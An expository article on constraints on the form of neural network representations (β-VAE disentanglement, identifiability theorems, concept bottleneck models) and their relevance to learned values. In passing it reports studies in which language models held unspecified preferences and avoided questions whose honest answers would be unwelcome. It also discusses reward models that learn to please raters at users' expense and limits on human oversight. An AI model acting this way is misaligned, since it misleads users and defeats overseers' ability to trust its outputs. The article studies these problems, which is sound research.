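# Constraints on the form of learned representations, and their effect on learned values

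## What a constraint on form is, and why one might want it

A neural network is a program that gets its behaviour from training on examples instead of from written rules. It passes numbers through layers of simple units to produce other numbers. For a given input, each unit computes one number, called its activation. The pattern of activations is the network's representation of the input, the internal form from which it computes its answer. In a standard example from *Desiderata for Representation Learning* (2021), the input is an image of a handwritten digit, given as 784 pixel values, and the representation summarizes it in a much shorter list of numbers.

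Those pixels depend on facts that nobody recorded, such as how thick the pen was or how far the writing slants. A latent variable is a quantity like these that helps explain the data but isn't observed directly. The latent space is the set of all values the representation can take. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections between units to lower a loss, a number that measures how badly the network does on its training examples.

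An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input and then tries to rebuild it. *Recent Advances in Autoencoder-Based Representation Learning* (Tschannen, Bachem and Lucic, 2018) describes one that compressed each image of a digit into just two numbers. Its loss rewarded good reconstructions and imposed a constraint on form by penalizing codes that strayed from a fixed, usually bell-shaped distribution. Although the loss contained no labels for digit or rotation, different renderings of the same digit ended up close together, and within each group the position tracked the digit's rotation.

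### Content and form

A developer can control a representation by specifying its content or by constraining its form. To specify content, the developer labels the training inputs (this bird has a red wing, this message is polite) and trains part of the network to reproduce the labels. A constraint on form restricts the representation's structure, such as how many units may be active, whether they may vary together, or which inputs must produce the same pattern. It leaves what the representation is about at least partly open.

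Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning*, put both into one formula:

total loss = task loss + λ × Ω

The task loss determines which information the representation has to keep. Ω, called a regularizer, measures how far the representation is from having the wanted structure, and λ sets how much that counts. For sparsity, Ω is the sum of the absolute sizes of the activations, so every active unit adds to the penalty and the network does best by leaving most of them at or near zero. Other entries in Li and colleagues' catalogue penalize information kept about the input, or force each input onto one of a finite list of codes. All of these express assumptions about the world in general, not about particular concepts such as wings or politeness. They resemble the priors listed in *Representation Learning* (2012), such as the assumption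 that only a small fraction of all possible factors matters for any one observation.

Methods lie on a scale between the two extremes, and the easiest way to place one is to ask what people have to supply.

| Constraint | What people supply | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck (each variable in one layer must match a named concept) | The concepts, and labels for them | What else the variables carry (leakage) |
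| Like treatment of paired inputs | Which changes should not matter | What the representation keeps |
| Invariance across environments | A division of the data by source | Which features turn out to be stable |
| Independent factors | Little beyond the data | Which factors, and what they mean |
| Sparsity | A degree of sparsity | What every unit stands for |

Even the constraints at the bottom of the table tend to involve some choice about content. Tschannen and colleagues concluded that the methods they reviewed, all of which used strong modelling assumptions, still relied heavily on implicit or explicit supervision. In *Constrained latent state modeling*, Quellec (2026) treats meaningfulness as relative to the application, so someone still has to decide which variation is signal and which is nuisance.

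### Three ways to impose a property

Suppose an image has only two pixels, x₁ and x₂, and a linear model predicts a·x₁ + b·x₂. The prediction should stay the same when the image flips left to right, which swaps x₁ and x₂. That happens for every image exactly when a = b.

A developer can build the constraint a = b into the architecture by using a single weight for both pixels, so that training cannot break the symmetry. Or the developer can keep both weights and add a regularizer, λ(a − b)², which penalizes any difference between them. A third option is to change only the data, pairing every training image with its mirror image and giving both the same target. The two pixels then predict the target equally well, so least-squares training settles on a = b.

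Duan and Montúfar (2025), in *Understanding Learning Invariance in Deep Linear Networks*, proved that this agreement extends to linear networks with many layers and a squared-error loss. With complete pairing, or as λ grows without limit, all three routes have the same best solution. Regularization adds points where the loss has zero slope, but these are saddle points, from which the loss can still decrease.

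Practical networks are not linear, and developers rarely supply every relevant pair. Duan and Montúfar cite experiments by Moskalev and colleagues in which invariance learned from augmented data decayed quickly as the data drifted, while regularized models kept their invariance. Architecture matters too. *The Loss Is Not Enough* (2026) compares three kinds of network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. A convolutional network, whose design assumes that nearby pixels are related, did best, followed by a vision transformer and then a plain network with no such assumption. The choice of network mattered most when the altered copies used in training varied least. An inductive bias is anything in the architecture, loss or training procedure that leads a learner to one solution rather than another when both fit the data, and a constraint on form is an inductive bias that someone chose deliberately.

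Many regularizers limit how much a representation reveals about something, usually measured by mutual information, which is the number of bits by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. A fair coin toss carries one bit of uncertainty. A representation that always records the result has one bit of mutual information with the toss, one that ignores the result has none, and one that records it correctly nine times in ten has about 0.53. In Quellec's framework, a penalty on mutual information with past inputs produces compression, and a penalty on mutual information with a nuisance, such as the conditions under which a clinic acquired an image, produces invariance to that nuisance. But mutual information doesn't depend on what the bits mean. If the input is two independent coin tosses and the limit is one bit, a representation can keep the first toss, the second, or only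 whether the two agree, and in each case it has one bit of mutual information with the input.

### Why a good score may not be enough

A model can be highly accurate and still rely on spurious features, which predict the right answer in training but don't make it right, and may fail to predict it on other data. *Focus On This, Not That! Steering LLMs with Adaptive Feature Specification* (2024) describes how language models can learn such features.

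A small simulation in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows that more data of the same kind does not fix this. The target depends on two hidden quantities. One observable feature tracks the first everywhere, while another tracks the second in training but with its sign reversed at test time. A model fitted to both features had a test error about 18 times its training error, whatever the sample size, while the error of a predictor built on the causal feature stayed flat. The case for constraining form is unusually clear here because, given data from both environments, requiring the fitted relation to hold in each would rule out the unstable feature without anyone having to identify it.

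Networks can also differ in internal structure when their behaviour is identical. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, studied tiny networks that take a pixel's coordinates and return its colour, so a single picture shows everything the network does. They compared a network from an open-ended evolutionary search with one trained in the conventional way to draw the same picture of a skull. The conventional network had split single concepts into disconnected pieces and tangled them with unrelated ones. When the researchers varied individual weights, the picture changed in far more meaningful ways in the evolved networks. Kumar and colleagues suspect that large models have the same flaws and generalize worse because of them. This is a hypothesis, and toy networks that draw one picture each are weak evidence for it. The comparison does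 show that outputs alone do not reveal the form of a representation.

### Learned values

If form affects how a system generalizes, it might also affect what the system values. Learned values are what a trained system in effect pursues or prefers, whether or not it feels anything. They may be found in a reward model, which is trained on human preferences to score outputs and whose scores are then used to train another model. They may also be found in a policy, the rule by which a system chooses what to do, where they show in the system's behaviour across situations.

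There is evidence that language models acquire preferences nobody specified. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) had 23 models choose between two outcomes at a time from a set of 500. In the largest models, preferences were circular (A over B, B over C, C over A) in less than 1% of sampled triples. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made 20 models carry out the tasks they picked. The models strongly avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome, and Wang and colleagues found many preferences that they could not trace to any training objective.

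The direct remedy would be to write down the right values and train on them. Juggins (2025), in *How to specify an alignment target*, breaks this into steps: a high-level idea, a detailed specification, and an encoding that a training process can use. "Human values" is only a high-level idea. People mean different things by "fairness" or "goodness", and even one person's values are not especially coherent. The AI company Anthropic has published a long attempt at a specification for its Claude models, *Claude's Constitution*. In it, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) warn that rules often fail to anticipate every situation, and that the document will probably be "unclear, underspecified, or even contradictory" in places.

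The other remedy would be to check what the system does and correct it, but there is too much to check, and some of it is hard to evaluate. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) starts from the observation that AI computations are too fast and complex to inspect exhaustively. Better judges and review interfaces would help, but *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) considers them likely to be insufficient for the tasks that are hardest to supervise. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no known literature on how to scale human oversight to the amount of code and experiments that automated AI research produces.

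A constraint on form seems to avoid both problems. A computer can evaluate a sparsity penalty, or compare two representations, on millions of inputs that no person has read, and nobody has to finish listing human values first. But a system could satisfy the constraint with values nobody wanted. A representation of what will please the rater can be just as sparse, stable and consistent as a representation of what is good for the user.

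### Three questions for any constraint

*Does training make the property hold?* Quellec distinguishes the property people want, the training objective used as a proxy for it, and the tests of whether the network has the property. A network can easily do well on the objective without having the property. For example, a developer who wants a system's internal states to follow one another predictably might penalize the distance between the predicted next state and the actual one. A network can bring that penalty to zero by giving every input the same representation, but that representation is useless. A low penalty is therefore weak evidence by itself, and someone has to measure the property separately, preferably on inputs not used in training.

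*Does the property single out the intended representation?* A representation is identifiable if the data and the stated conditions leave only one possible answer, up to harmless relabelling. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, distinguish two kinds of identifiability. Statistical identifiability means that every training run arrives at the same representation, give or take a simple transformation such as a rotation. Structural identifiability means that the representation matches some component of the process that produced the data. Consistency between runs is easier to get, but it is not enough for values, since every run might produce a model that aims to please the rater. Locatello (2021), in *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning*, proves that identifying independent factors without supervision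 is impossible.

An experiment by Li and colleagues shows how much a constraint can leave undetermined in practice. They used synthetic images whose true latent variables they knew, kept the constraint fixed and changed only the task. They measured the average correlation between learned and true variables, where 1 is a perfect match. The correlation was 0.62 when the network learned to recognize two altered copies of the same image, and 0.38 when it learned to fill in hidden parts of an image. In the same kind of comparison on video, it ranged from 0.08 to 0.36.

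A model's behaviour may not depend on the representation a developer constrains. A probe, a small classifier trained to read a property off a model's activations, may find the structure the developer asked for even though the model computes its answers in some other way. Measured preferences can have a similar problem. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted preference rankings to seven language models, and the rankings predicted held-out choices with 94% accuracy on average. They then told each model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its essay, grant abstract, incident report or translation won a competition. Blind judges preferred the work done for a highly ranked outcome over the work done for a low-ranked one 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Work done after a plain exhortation to do well won 76.8% of its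 comparisons. The gap may not be universal, since Zhou and Ackerman cite work by Slama and colleagues in which preferences did match donation advice and refusals. Still, a structure that researchers can reliably read off a model may have no effect on what the model does. They can test whether a representation has an effect by altering it and seeing whether the output changes.

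## Disentanglement: asking for independent factors

An apple's size and colour can vary separately, and disentanglement aims for a representation in which they vary separately too. A factor of variation is any property that differs from one observation to the next, such as size, colour, position or lighting. *β-VAE* (Higgins, Matthey and colleagues, 2017) calls a representation disentangled when each of its coordinates (the numbers that make it up) responds to changes in one factor and is relatively insensitive to changes in the others.

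People could interpret such a representation more easily, and a classifier that relied only on the shape coordinate would keep working when the colours changed. Likewise, if what pleases a rater and what benefits a user had separate coordinates, a developer could build a reward model that used only the benefit coordinate.

The direct way to make the coordinates match the factors would be to label the factors. Much of the research has tried to do without labels by requiring only that the coordinates be statistically independent, so that knowing one gives no information about the others. The hope is that independent coordinates will match the factors. Higgins and colleagues themselves warned that independence does not guarantee this, because older techniques such as principal component analysis also project data onto independent directions, and those directions generally do not match any factor.

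### The variational autoencoder and its relatives

A variational autoencoder (VAE) encodes an image as a probability distribution over the latent space, whereas an ordinary autoencoder encodes it as a single point. For each latent coordinate, the encoder network outputs a mean μ and a variance σ². The VAE then draws a random number from the normal distribution with that mean and variance, and the decoder network rebuilds the image from the numbers drawn. Training also pushes each image's distribution towards a fixed distribution, the prior, which is usually an independent standard normal (mean 0, variance 1) in each coordinate.

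The β-VAE of Higgins and colleagues has this loss:

loss = reconstruction error + β × KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

Here x is the image, z the list of latent numbers, q(z|x) the cloud for that image and p(z) the prior. The reconstruction error is −log p(x|z), averaged over the random draws, and it is low when the decoder gives the original image a high probability. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero only when they are the same. For a single coordinate with mean μ and standard deviation σ, it equals ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²). A coordinate that doesn't depend on the image, with μ = 0 and σ = 1, adds nothing to the loss, while one with μ = 2 and σ = 0.1 adds about 3.8. Using a coordinate therefore reduces the total loss only if it lowers the reconstruction error by more than it adds to the penalty.

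Setting β = 1 gives the ordinary VAE. Higgins and colleagues raised β to 5 for pictures of chairs, 20 for rendered faces and 250 for photographs of celebrities. On the photographs, separate coordinates came to control the direction of the face, the emotion and the hair style, while the ordinary VAE mixed the direction of the face with emotion, glasses and gender. The higher β also made the reconstructions lose fine detail. Developers can't calculate the best β in advance, so Higgins and colleagues estimated it using some labels or by looking at the pictures.

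Why should a larger β separate factors at all? Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, answered this by splitting the penalty, averaged over the data set, into three parts:

average KL = I(x; z) + TC(z) + Σⱼ KL(q(zⱼ) ‖ p(zⱼ))

I(x; z) is the mutual information between image and representation. TC(z), the total correlation, is KL(q(z) ‖ ∏ⱼ q(zⱼ)), where q(z) is the distribution of latent numbers over the whole data set. It measures how far the coordinates are from being independent, and it is zero exactly when the coordinates are independent. The remaining sum measures how far each coordinate's own distribution is from its prior.

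A β-VAE multiplies every part of the KL term by β, so it loses some information about the image in making the factors more independent. Kim and Mnih (2018), in *Disentangling by Factorising*, considered the extra penalty on information neither necessary nor desirable. Their FactorVAE adds only γ × TC(z) to the ordinary VAE loss. The β-TCVAE of Chen and colleagues gives the total correlation a weight of β and the other parts of the KL term a weight of 1, which is the same objective with β = 1 + γ.

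The methods differ in how they estimate the total correlation, which depends on the whole data set. Kim and Mnih shuffle each coordinate separately across a batch of images, which destroys any dependence between coordinates, and train a second network to tell the shuffled lists from the original ones. The better the second network does, the more the original coordinates depend on each other. Chen and colleagues use a weighted estimate from each batch, which needs no second network but is biased.

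Kim and Mnih also point out that low total correlation is necessary but not sufficient for disentanglement, since an encoder that ignores its input and always outputs the prior has a total correlation of zero.

### The Mutual Information Gap

To compare methods, researchers need a score. Chen and colleagues proposed the Mutual Information Gap (MIG), which they compute on data whose true factors v₁, …, v_K they know:

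MIG = average over factors k of [I(z_best; vₖ) − I(z_second; vₖ)] / H(vₖ)

For each factor vₖ, z_best is the coordinate that shares the most mutual information with it, and z_second is the coordinate that shares the second most. H(vₖ) is the factor's entropy, which measures its uncertainty in bits. Dividing by H(vₖ) puts the score between 0 and 1.

Suppose the factors are two fair coin tosses. A representation that records each toss in its own coordinate has a MIG of 1. Another representation records the first toss in one coordinate and whether the two tosses agree in the other. These coordinates are also independent, and together they determine both tosses. The first toss has a gap of 1, but neither coordinate alone carries any information about the second toss, so its gap is 0 and the MIG is 0.5. Total correlation is zero for both representations, so it does not distinguish them.

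Disentanglement scores can also fail. Higgins and colleagues had measured disentanglement by the accuracy of a simple classifier that predicts which factor the experimenter held fixed. Kim and Mnih found a β-VAE that captured position and size but did not represent the orientation of the shapes. It still got a perfect score, because the classifier identified orientation by elimination.

### Why independence cannot be enough

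Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that this is a general problem. Their Theorem 1 applies to any vector z of two or more independent latent variables that has a probability density. For any such z, there are infinitely many invertible functions f such that f(z) has the same distribution as z, but almost everywhere a change in any one coordinate of z changes every coordinate of f(z). The paper calls z and f(z) completely entangled.

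Two standard normal variables are enough to see why. Let z₁ be the size of a shape and z₂ its brightness, independent of each other, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Rotate the plane by 45 degrees:

u₁ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2
u₂ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2

The joint density of z₁ and z₂ is (1/2π) × exp(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2), which depends only on the distance from the origin. A rotation leaves that distance unchanged, so u₁² + u₂² = z₁² + z₂². It also doesn't stretch the plane, so u₁ and u₂ have the same joint density as z₁ and z₂ and are also independent standard normals. But making the shape one unit larger, at the same brightness, raises both u₁ and u₂ by about 0.71. Each factor has the same mutual information with both new coordinates, so the MIG is 0.

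Suppose one decoder draws the right picture from z₁ and z₂, and another first rotates u₁ and u₂ back to z₁ and z₂ and then draws the same picture. The two models produce the same images with the same probabilities, so a learner that sees only images cannot tell which model produced them, however many it sees. A representation that is disentangled with respect to size and brightness is entangled with respect to u₁ and u₂, and the images provide no evidence that size and brightness are the real factors.

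The bell curve simplifies the example, but the proof does not require it. Locatello and colleagues replace each variable by its percentile, convert the percentiles to standard normal values, rotate those so that every coordinate mixes with every other, and then reverse the first two steps. The resulting variables have the original distribution, whatever it was, but each one depends on all of the original variables. Infinitely many rotations work, which gives the infinite family.

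Statisticians had known a version of this for decades. Independent component analysis (ICA) tries to recover independent sources from mixed recordings. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) reviews its theory. When the mixing is linear and the sources are not normally distributed, ICA can recover them up to order and scale, because a sum of independent variables is closer to a normal distribution than the variables themselves are. When the mixing may be any smooth invertible function, recovery fails. Georges Darmois gave the construction behind this result in 1952, and Hyvärinen and Pajunen generalized it slightly in 1999.

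The construction works on any two variables, such as height and weight. It replaces each person's weight with its percentile among people of the same height. These percentiles are spread evenly from 0 to 100 at every height, so the new variable is independent of height. Height and weight-for-height would then count as independent components, but so would weight and height-for-weight. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) points out the absurd consequence that, judging by independence alone, any observed variable could be an independent component. Locatello and colleagues added an explicit construction of alternatives that are completely entangled in the sense that matters to machine learning.

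An independence penalty could affect learned values in the same way as it affects height and weight. In preference data, answers that please the rater tend to be good for the user, so a representation with one coordinate for pleasing the rater and one for benefit to the user would have a positive total correlation. The total correlation could be zero if the second coordinate instead measured how beneficial an answer is compared with equally pleasing answers. The penalty would favour this representation, but a developer who wants to reward benefit would have to combine the two coordinates to measure it.

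### What 12,000 models showed

A theorem about all possible data need not describe the data people have. Images of real objects might have some structure that leads a VAE to the right answer, as the published pictures suggested. To test this, Locatello and colleagues ran a large experiment with six methods: β-VAE, FactorVAE, β-TCVAE, AnnealedVAE (which gradually loosens the limit on information), and two versions of DIP-VAE (which penalizes covariance between coordinates). They trained each method at six regularization strengths on seven data sets, using 50 random seeds for each combination, for a total of more than 12,000 models. The seeds fix chance elements of training, such as the initial weights. All the models used the same network design with ten latent coordinates, and all the data sets consisted of simple images with known factors.

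As regularization grew stronger, the total correlation of the randomly drawn latent numbers generally fell, as the penalties intended. But the total correlation of the means μ, which researchers normally use as the representation, generally rose. The exception was the DIP-VAE version that penalizes covariance between the means directly.

Noise can explain such a gap. Suppose two coordinates have the same mean for every image, this mean has a variance of 0.01 across images, and the encoder adds independent noise of variance 0.99 to each coordinate. The sampled values then have a correlation of 0.01, while the means have a correlation of 1.

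The choice of method mattered less than the papers introducing new methods would suggest. The objective explained 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores on average, and the objective and regularization strength together explained 59%. The random seed accounted for the remaining 41%, and a run with a good seed and poor settings often beat one with a bad seed and good settings. Locatello and colleagues fixed the settings in advance, so some methods might have done better with different settings, but their scores would still have depended on the seed.

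Because luck matters so much, a developer has to be able to recognize a good run, and the study found no way to do that without labels. Reconstruction error, the KL penalty, the full training objective and the estimated total correlation showed no consistent relation to disentanglement scores. The researchers also tested whether the best setting on one data set, where labels were available, would work on another. A model trained with that setting did at least as well as a randomly chosen model 59.3% of the time, and 54.9% when a different disentanglement score was also used. If the setting made no difference, the figure would be about 50%. Even on the same data set with the same score, the setting succeeded only 80.7% of the time with a new seed.

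Separating the factors also did not reliably let classifiers learn from fewer examples, the benefit that advocates of disentanglement had most often promised. The researchers trained classifiers to recover the true factors and divided their accuracy with 100 labelled examples by their accuracy with 10,000. This ratio was not reliably higher for models with higher disentanglement scores. This evidence is weaker than the rest, as Locatello and colleagues acknowledge, because few of the models were well disentangled. They did not test interpretability or fairness. In *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) they list later studies that found disentanglement useful for fairness and for abstract visual reasoning.

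The scores measure somewhat different things, which is part of the difficulty. In the 2019 study, most of them correlated with one another, though how strongly depended on the data set. An extended version with more than 14,000 models, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), found systematic differences between the scores, both in their definitions of disentanglement and in their methods of estimating it.

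### What restores identifiability

Locatello and colleagues concluded that disentanglement needs something besides independence to pick out the factors, and that researchers should say what it is. The rotated pair u₁ and u₂ is a convenient test, since anything that restores identifiability has to rule it out.

*Time.* In a video, a factor's value in one frame can be correlated with its value in the next. Suppose size changes slowly, with a correlation of 0.9 between consecutive frames, and brightness flickers, with a correlation of 0.1. Size now and brightness one frame ago are still independent. But the covariance between u₁ now and u₂ one frame ago is (0.9 − 0.1)/2 = 0.4, so requiring independence across frames as well as within them excludes the rotation. If the two correlations were equal, this covariance would be zero and the rotation would not be excluded. Theorems of this kind therefore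 need conditions on the factors. One theorem that Hyvärinen and colleagues review requires every factor to have a different pattern of correlation over time, a condition they call rather unrealistic. Later results instead require the factors to be sufficiently dependent over time and to depart sufficiently from the bell curve.

With an *auxiliary variable*, the learner also observes something that changes the distribution of the factors, such as the person, country or period an observation came from. If size has variance 1 in one group and 4 in another, while brightness has variance 1 in both, then u₁ and u₂ have covariance (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5 in the second group, so the rotation again fails to give independent factors.

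In the general proof, the logarithm of the data's density within each group is a sum of terms, one for each source, plus a term for how the mixing function stretches space. The stretching is the same in every group, so subtracting one group's equation from another's removes that term. The remaining linear equations relate the true sources to any alternative explanation of the data. With more groups than dimensions, and enough variation between the groups, these equations leave only a linear mixture, which ordinary ICA can undo.

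Even then, these theorems recover each source only up to some function of that source alone, and in the simplest models only its square. Stronger results still leave the order and sign of the sources undetermined. For images, this ambiguity is mostly harmless relabelling, but for values it matters. If a coordinate measures how much a user gains or loses, its square is the same for a loss as for a gain of equal size, and if the sign is undetermined, it is unclear which of the two to pursue. Someone would still have to look at labelled cases to find out.

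*Pairs and labels.* If a learner knows that two images differ in only one factor, it can require that only one coordinate change between them. Making a shape brighter changes both u₁ and u₂, so a pair of images that differ only in brightness rules out the rotation. A few labelled examples help more directly, by showing which coordinate tracks size and giving developers a way to choose among runs. Locatello and colleagues recommend both in their commentary, though using either means giving up the goal of learning from unlabelled data alone.

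*A restricted class of functions.* The remaining option is to restrict the functions that produce data from the factors. Requiring them to be linear works if at most one factor is normally distributed, but real images are not linear functions of their factors. Hyvärinen and colleagues describe several milder restrictions, such as letting each factor influence only some of the observed variables. Other work changes the requirement of independence. Sparse autoencoders are trained to have few active coordinates, and research on natural latents concerns when different learners must arrive at equivalent latent variables.

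### Factors that act in different directions

*Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer, 2026) takes the approach of restricting functions. Simon and colleagues argue that two factors are distinct because they change the observation in different ways, and that independence was the wrong property to ask for. Hair length and gender, for example, are different concepts even though they are correlated in photographs.

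Simon and colleagues express this with the Jacobian, a table showing how much each pixel changes for a tiny change in each factor. Each factor has one column, and any two columns must be orthogonal, meaning that if you multiply the two factors' effects on each pixel and add up the products over all pixels, the total is zero. If one factor changes only a shape and another only the background, the total is zero because no pixel is affected by both. Factors may also affect the same pixels, as long as the products cancel out.

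Simon and colleagues prove that, with further assumptions, orthogonality identifies the factors without labels, up to their order and a rescaling of each. They present this as a challenge to the impossibility claims, but it does not contradict Theorem 1, which rules out success only for a learner with no assumptions about how factors produce data. Orthogonality alone does not always exclude the 45-degree rotation. If size and brightness act on the pixels in orthogonal directions and with equal strength, so do u₁ and u₂. The theorem therefore relies on its other assumptions to exclude the rotation, and these are considerable.

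- The function from factors to data must be invertible and extremely smooth (analytic, meaning that its behaviour near one point fixes it everywhere), and it must stay well behaved at the extremes of each factor's range.
- Orthogonality must hold at every point. There is also a condition on how the directions of influence turn from place to place: what happens when factors vary one at a time must settle what happens when they vary together.
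- Either the factors are independent and at most one of them is normally distributed, or each has a bounded range and every combination of values can occur.

The last alternative allows for correlated factors. Simon and colleagues give the example of a ball on a field, whose position can be described by its distances along and across the field or by its distance and direction from the centre. Both descriptions satisfy orthogonality. On a rectangular field, every distance along can occur with every distance across, but the greatest possible distance from the centre depends on the direction, so the theorem favours the rectangular description. On a curved stretch of running track, it would favour distance and direction from the centre of the curve. The factors therefore depend on the shape of the region that the data cover.

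Simon and colleagues trained 720 models on synthetic data with three, six or nine factors. Models trained without the orthogonality penalty fitted the data well but consistently failed to recover the factors. Adding the penalty made recovery far better, often almost perfect, and it worked about as well when the factors were correlated. The researchers generated the data to satisfy the theorem's assumptions, so the results confirm the mathematics but do not show that natural data meet those assumptions.

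VAEs sometimes disentangle factors even though independence alone is not enough, and the noise in their encoders helps explain why. A standard VAE encoder adds noise to each coordinate separately, so the noise is uncorrelated across coordinates. Suppose a good reconstruction needs a precise size (noise variance 0.01) but tolerates an imprecise brightness (0.25). In the rotated coordinates, the same noise has a covariance of −0.12, which a standard encoder cannot produce. The encoder can match the prior equally well in either set of coordinates, but it reconstructs more efficiently in the unrotated ones, so training favors them.

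Simon and colleagues removed this preference by giving a β-VAE a more flexible kind of noise, without changing the pressure towards independence. Over ten seeds, the average MIG fell from 0.107 to 0.044 on dSprites (simple white shapes) and from 0.228 to 0.062 on 3DShapes (rendered coloured objects). This is good evidence that the pressure towards independence was not the only cause of the disentanglement. But a perfect score is 1, so the standard model was far from disentangled even on these toy images.

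Several problems make it hard to apply this result to a system's values. Enforcing orthogonality in large networks is still an open problem. Simon and colleagues also use orthogonality to define a meaningful factor, not as a property to check in a given data set. This definition is plausible for position and lighting. Nobody has shown that honesty and politeness affect a text in orthogonal directions, and since words are discrete, it isn't obvious what a tiny change in a text would be.

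The requirement that all combinations occur is easier to apply. Simon and colleagues give the example of one variable that influences another. If the first fully determines the second, some combinations never occur, and the two can't be separated without further supervision. If the first only makes one value of the second likely, say nine times in ten, every combination still occurs and the requirement is met. By that standard, a strong correlation between pleasing a rater and benefiting a user would not in itself prevent a model from learning them as separate factors. But the preference data would have to include answers that please the rater and harm the user, and answers that help the user and annoy the rater.

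## Concept bottlenecks: asking for named intermediate variables

A concept bottleneck model predicts a set of concepts from its input, then computes its answer from those concepts alone. The concepts are human-named properties, such as wing colour, that people choose and use to label the training examples. Without these labels, a developer could only hope that some coordinate of the representation would match a factor people care about.

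Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) revived this older design for modern networks in *Concept Bottleneck Models*. One of their models graded the severity of arthritis in knee x-rays. Its ten concepts were signs that radiologists already use, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. A radiologist could read the model's score for each sign, overwrite a wrong one and see how the grade changed.

### How the design works

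The model has two parts. An encoder g turns the input x into one score per concept, ĉ = g(x), and a predictor f, usually much smaller, turns the scores into an answer, ŷ = f(ĉ). Koh and colleagues compared three ways to train them:

- *Independent* training fits g to the labelled concepts and f to the true concepts. The two parts first work together after training.
- *Sequential* training fits g first and then fits f to the scores that g produces, so f can adapt to g's mistakes.
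- *Joint* training fits both parts at once, using the loss below.

loss = answer loss + λ × concept loss

In joint training, the answer loss also changes g, so the scores can drift from the labelled concepts if that improves the answers. A larger λ keeps the scores closer to those concepts. With λ = 0 the model is an ordinary network, and as λ grows without limit, joint training approaches sequential training.

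On 36,369 x-rays graded from 0 to 3, the joint and sequential models had a root-mean-square error of 0.418, slightly better than an ordinary network's 0.441. On photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 attributes as concepts, the bottleneck models were less accurate than the ordinary network, which misidentified 17.5% of the birds. The joint model misidentified 19.9%, and the sequential and independent models about 24%.

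Correcting a concept score is called an intervention. Koh and colleagues simulated interventions by replacing predicted concept values with the true ones, and correcting two concepts cut the error on the x-rays from over 0.4 to about 0.3. An ordinary network has no concept scores to correct. A probe might find bone spurs in its activations, but it would be unclear how to change that concept without changing anything else.

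The bottleneck also reduced reliance on a spurious feature. Koh and colleagues pasted each bird species onto its own kind of background for training, then shuffled the backgrounds for testing. The ordinary network misclassified 62.7% of the test birds, and the jointly trained bottleneck model 48.2%. Several species share each attribute, so no attribute goes with a single background. Koh and colleagues stress that the benefit depends on which concepts people choose and on how the data change. A similar benefit would be useful for learned values, and researchers have since put concept bottlenecks into reward models and game-playing agents.

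With λ set to 0.01 on the x-rays, however, giving the model the true concept values made its predictions slightly worse. Its scores evidently represented something other than the concepts they were named after.

### Bottlenecks in language models

Labelling every concept by hand is expensive, so many concept bottleneck models for text get their concepts from a language model. *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026) lists several. In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) built a text classifier this way. They asked ChatGPT for a few hundred concepts per data set, grouped by class, and used a second model to score how closely each text matched each concept. They then set the score to zero wherever the text and concept belonged to different classes, and trained the bottleneck on the resulting scores.

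This last step raised accuracy by 3.5 percentage points on average, to about the level of an ordinary network. But it also made the concept labels depend on the correct answer. If "overpriced" is on the list for negative reviews, its target is zero for every positive review, even those that complain about the price, so a unit that matches these labels perfectly doesn't quite mean "overpriced".

The unit still had a recognizable effect. When Sun and colleagues switched it off, the predictions for 2,726 restaurant and shop reviews changed from negative to positive, and a separate language model classified 79% of these reviews as describing something overpriced.

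Generating text is harder, because no list of concepts covers everything needed to choose the next word. Sun and colleagues therefore added a side layer of unnamed units next to the concept layer. The model could then use the side layer for everything and bypass the concepts. To prevent this, they trained a small classifier to predict the concepts from the side layer, and trained the side layer to make that classifier do no better than chance.

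They tested control by setting one concept's unit to a high value and checking whether the model wrote about that concept. On encyclopedia entries in 14 categories, this worked 76% of the time with the extra training and 21% without it. The concept units identified the category of a given text about 99% of the time in both versions, so a unit can track a concept almost perfectly and still have little influence on what the model writes. Even with the extra training, the side layer could hold concept information in a form that the small classifier, which was linear, can't read.

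Sun and colleagues also gave a chatbot one unit for harmless responses and another for toxic ones, and the chatbot followed the setting about 91% of the time. Since the units can be set to produce either kind of response, the safety of this control depends on who sets them.

*Concept Bottleneck Language Models For protein design* (2024) uses a concept layer to control a whole protein sequence while the model still generates it piece by piece. A developer can also make a bottleneck from an existing language model by having it answer fixed questions about an input and applying a rule to the answers. Such systems can decide whether an AI agent may take its next action. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues point out in *Measuring What Matters* (2026) that these systems are concept bottleneck models with the questions as concepts.

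### Leakage

Suppose a model has to tell crows from ravens, half the photographs show crows and half show ravens, and the only concept is "black wings". Both birds have black wings, so knowing the true value of the concept doesn't help to tell them apart. But suppose the encoder gives every crow a score of 0.9 and every raven a score of 0.7. If any score above 0.5 counts as "black wings", the encoder labels the concept correctly for every bird. The predictor can also identify the species of every bird by checking whether the score is above 0.8.

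Leakage is information that a concept's variable carries beyond the value of the concept. Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026), in *CBM-Bench*, measure it with a concept-to-label leakage score (CTL), which they take from earlier work by Parisini and colleagues:

CTL = max(0, [I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y)] / H(y))

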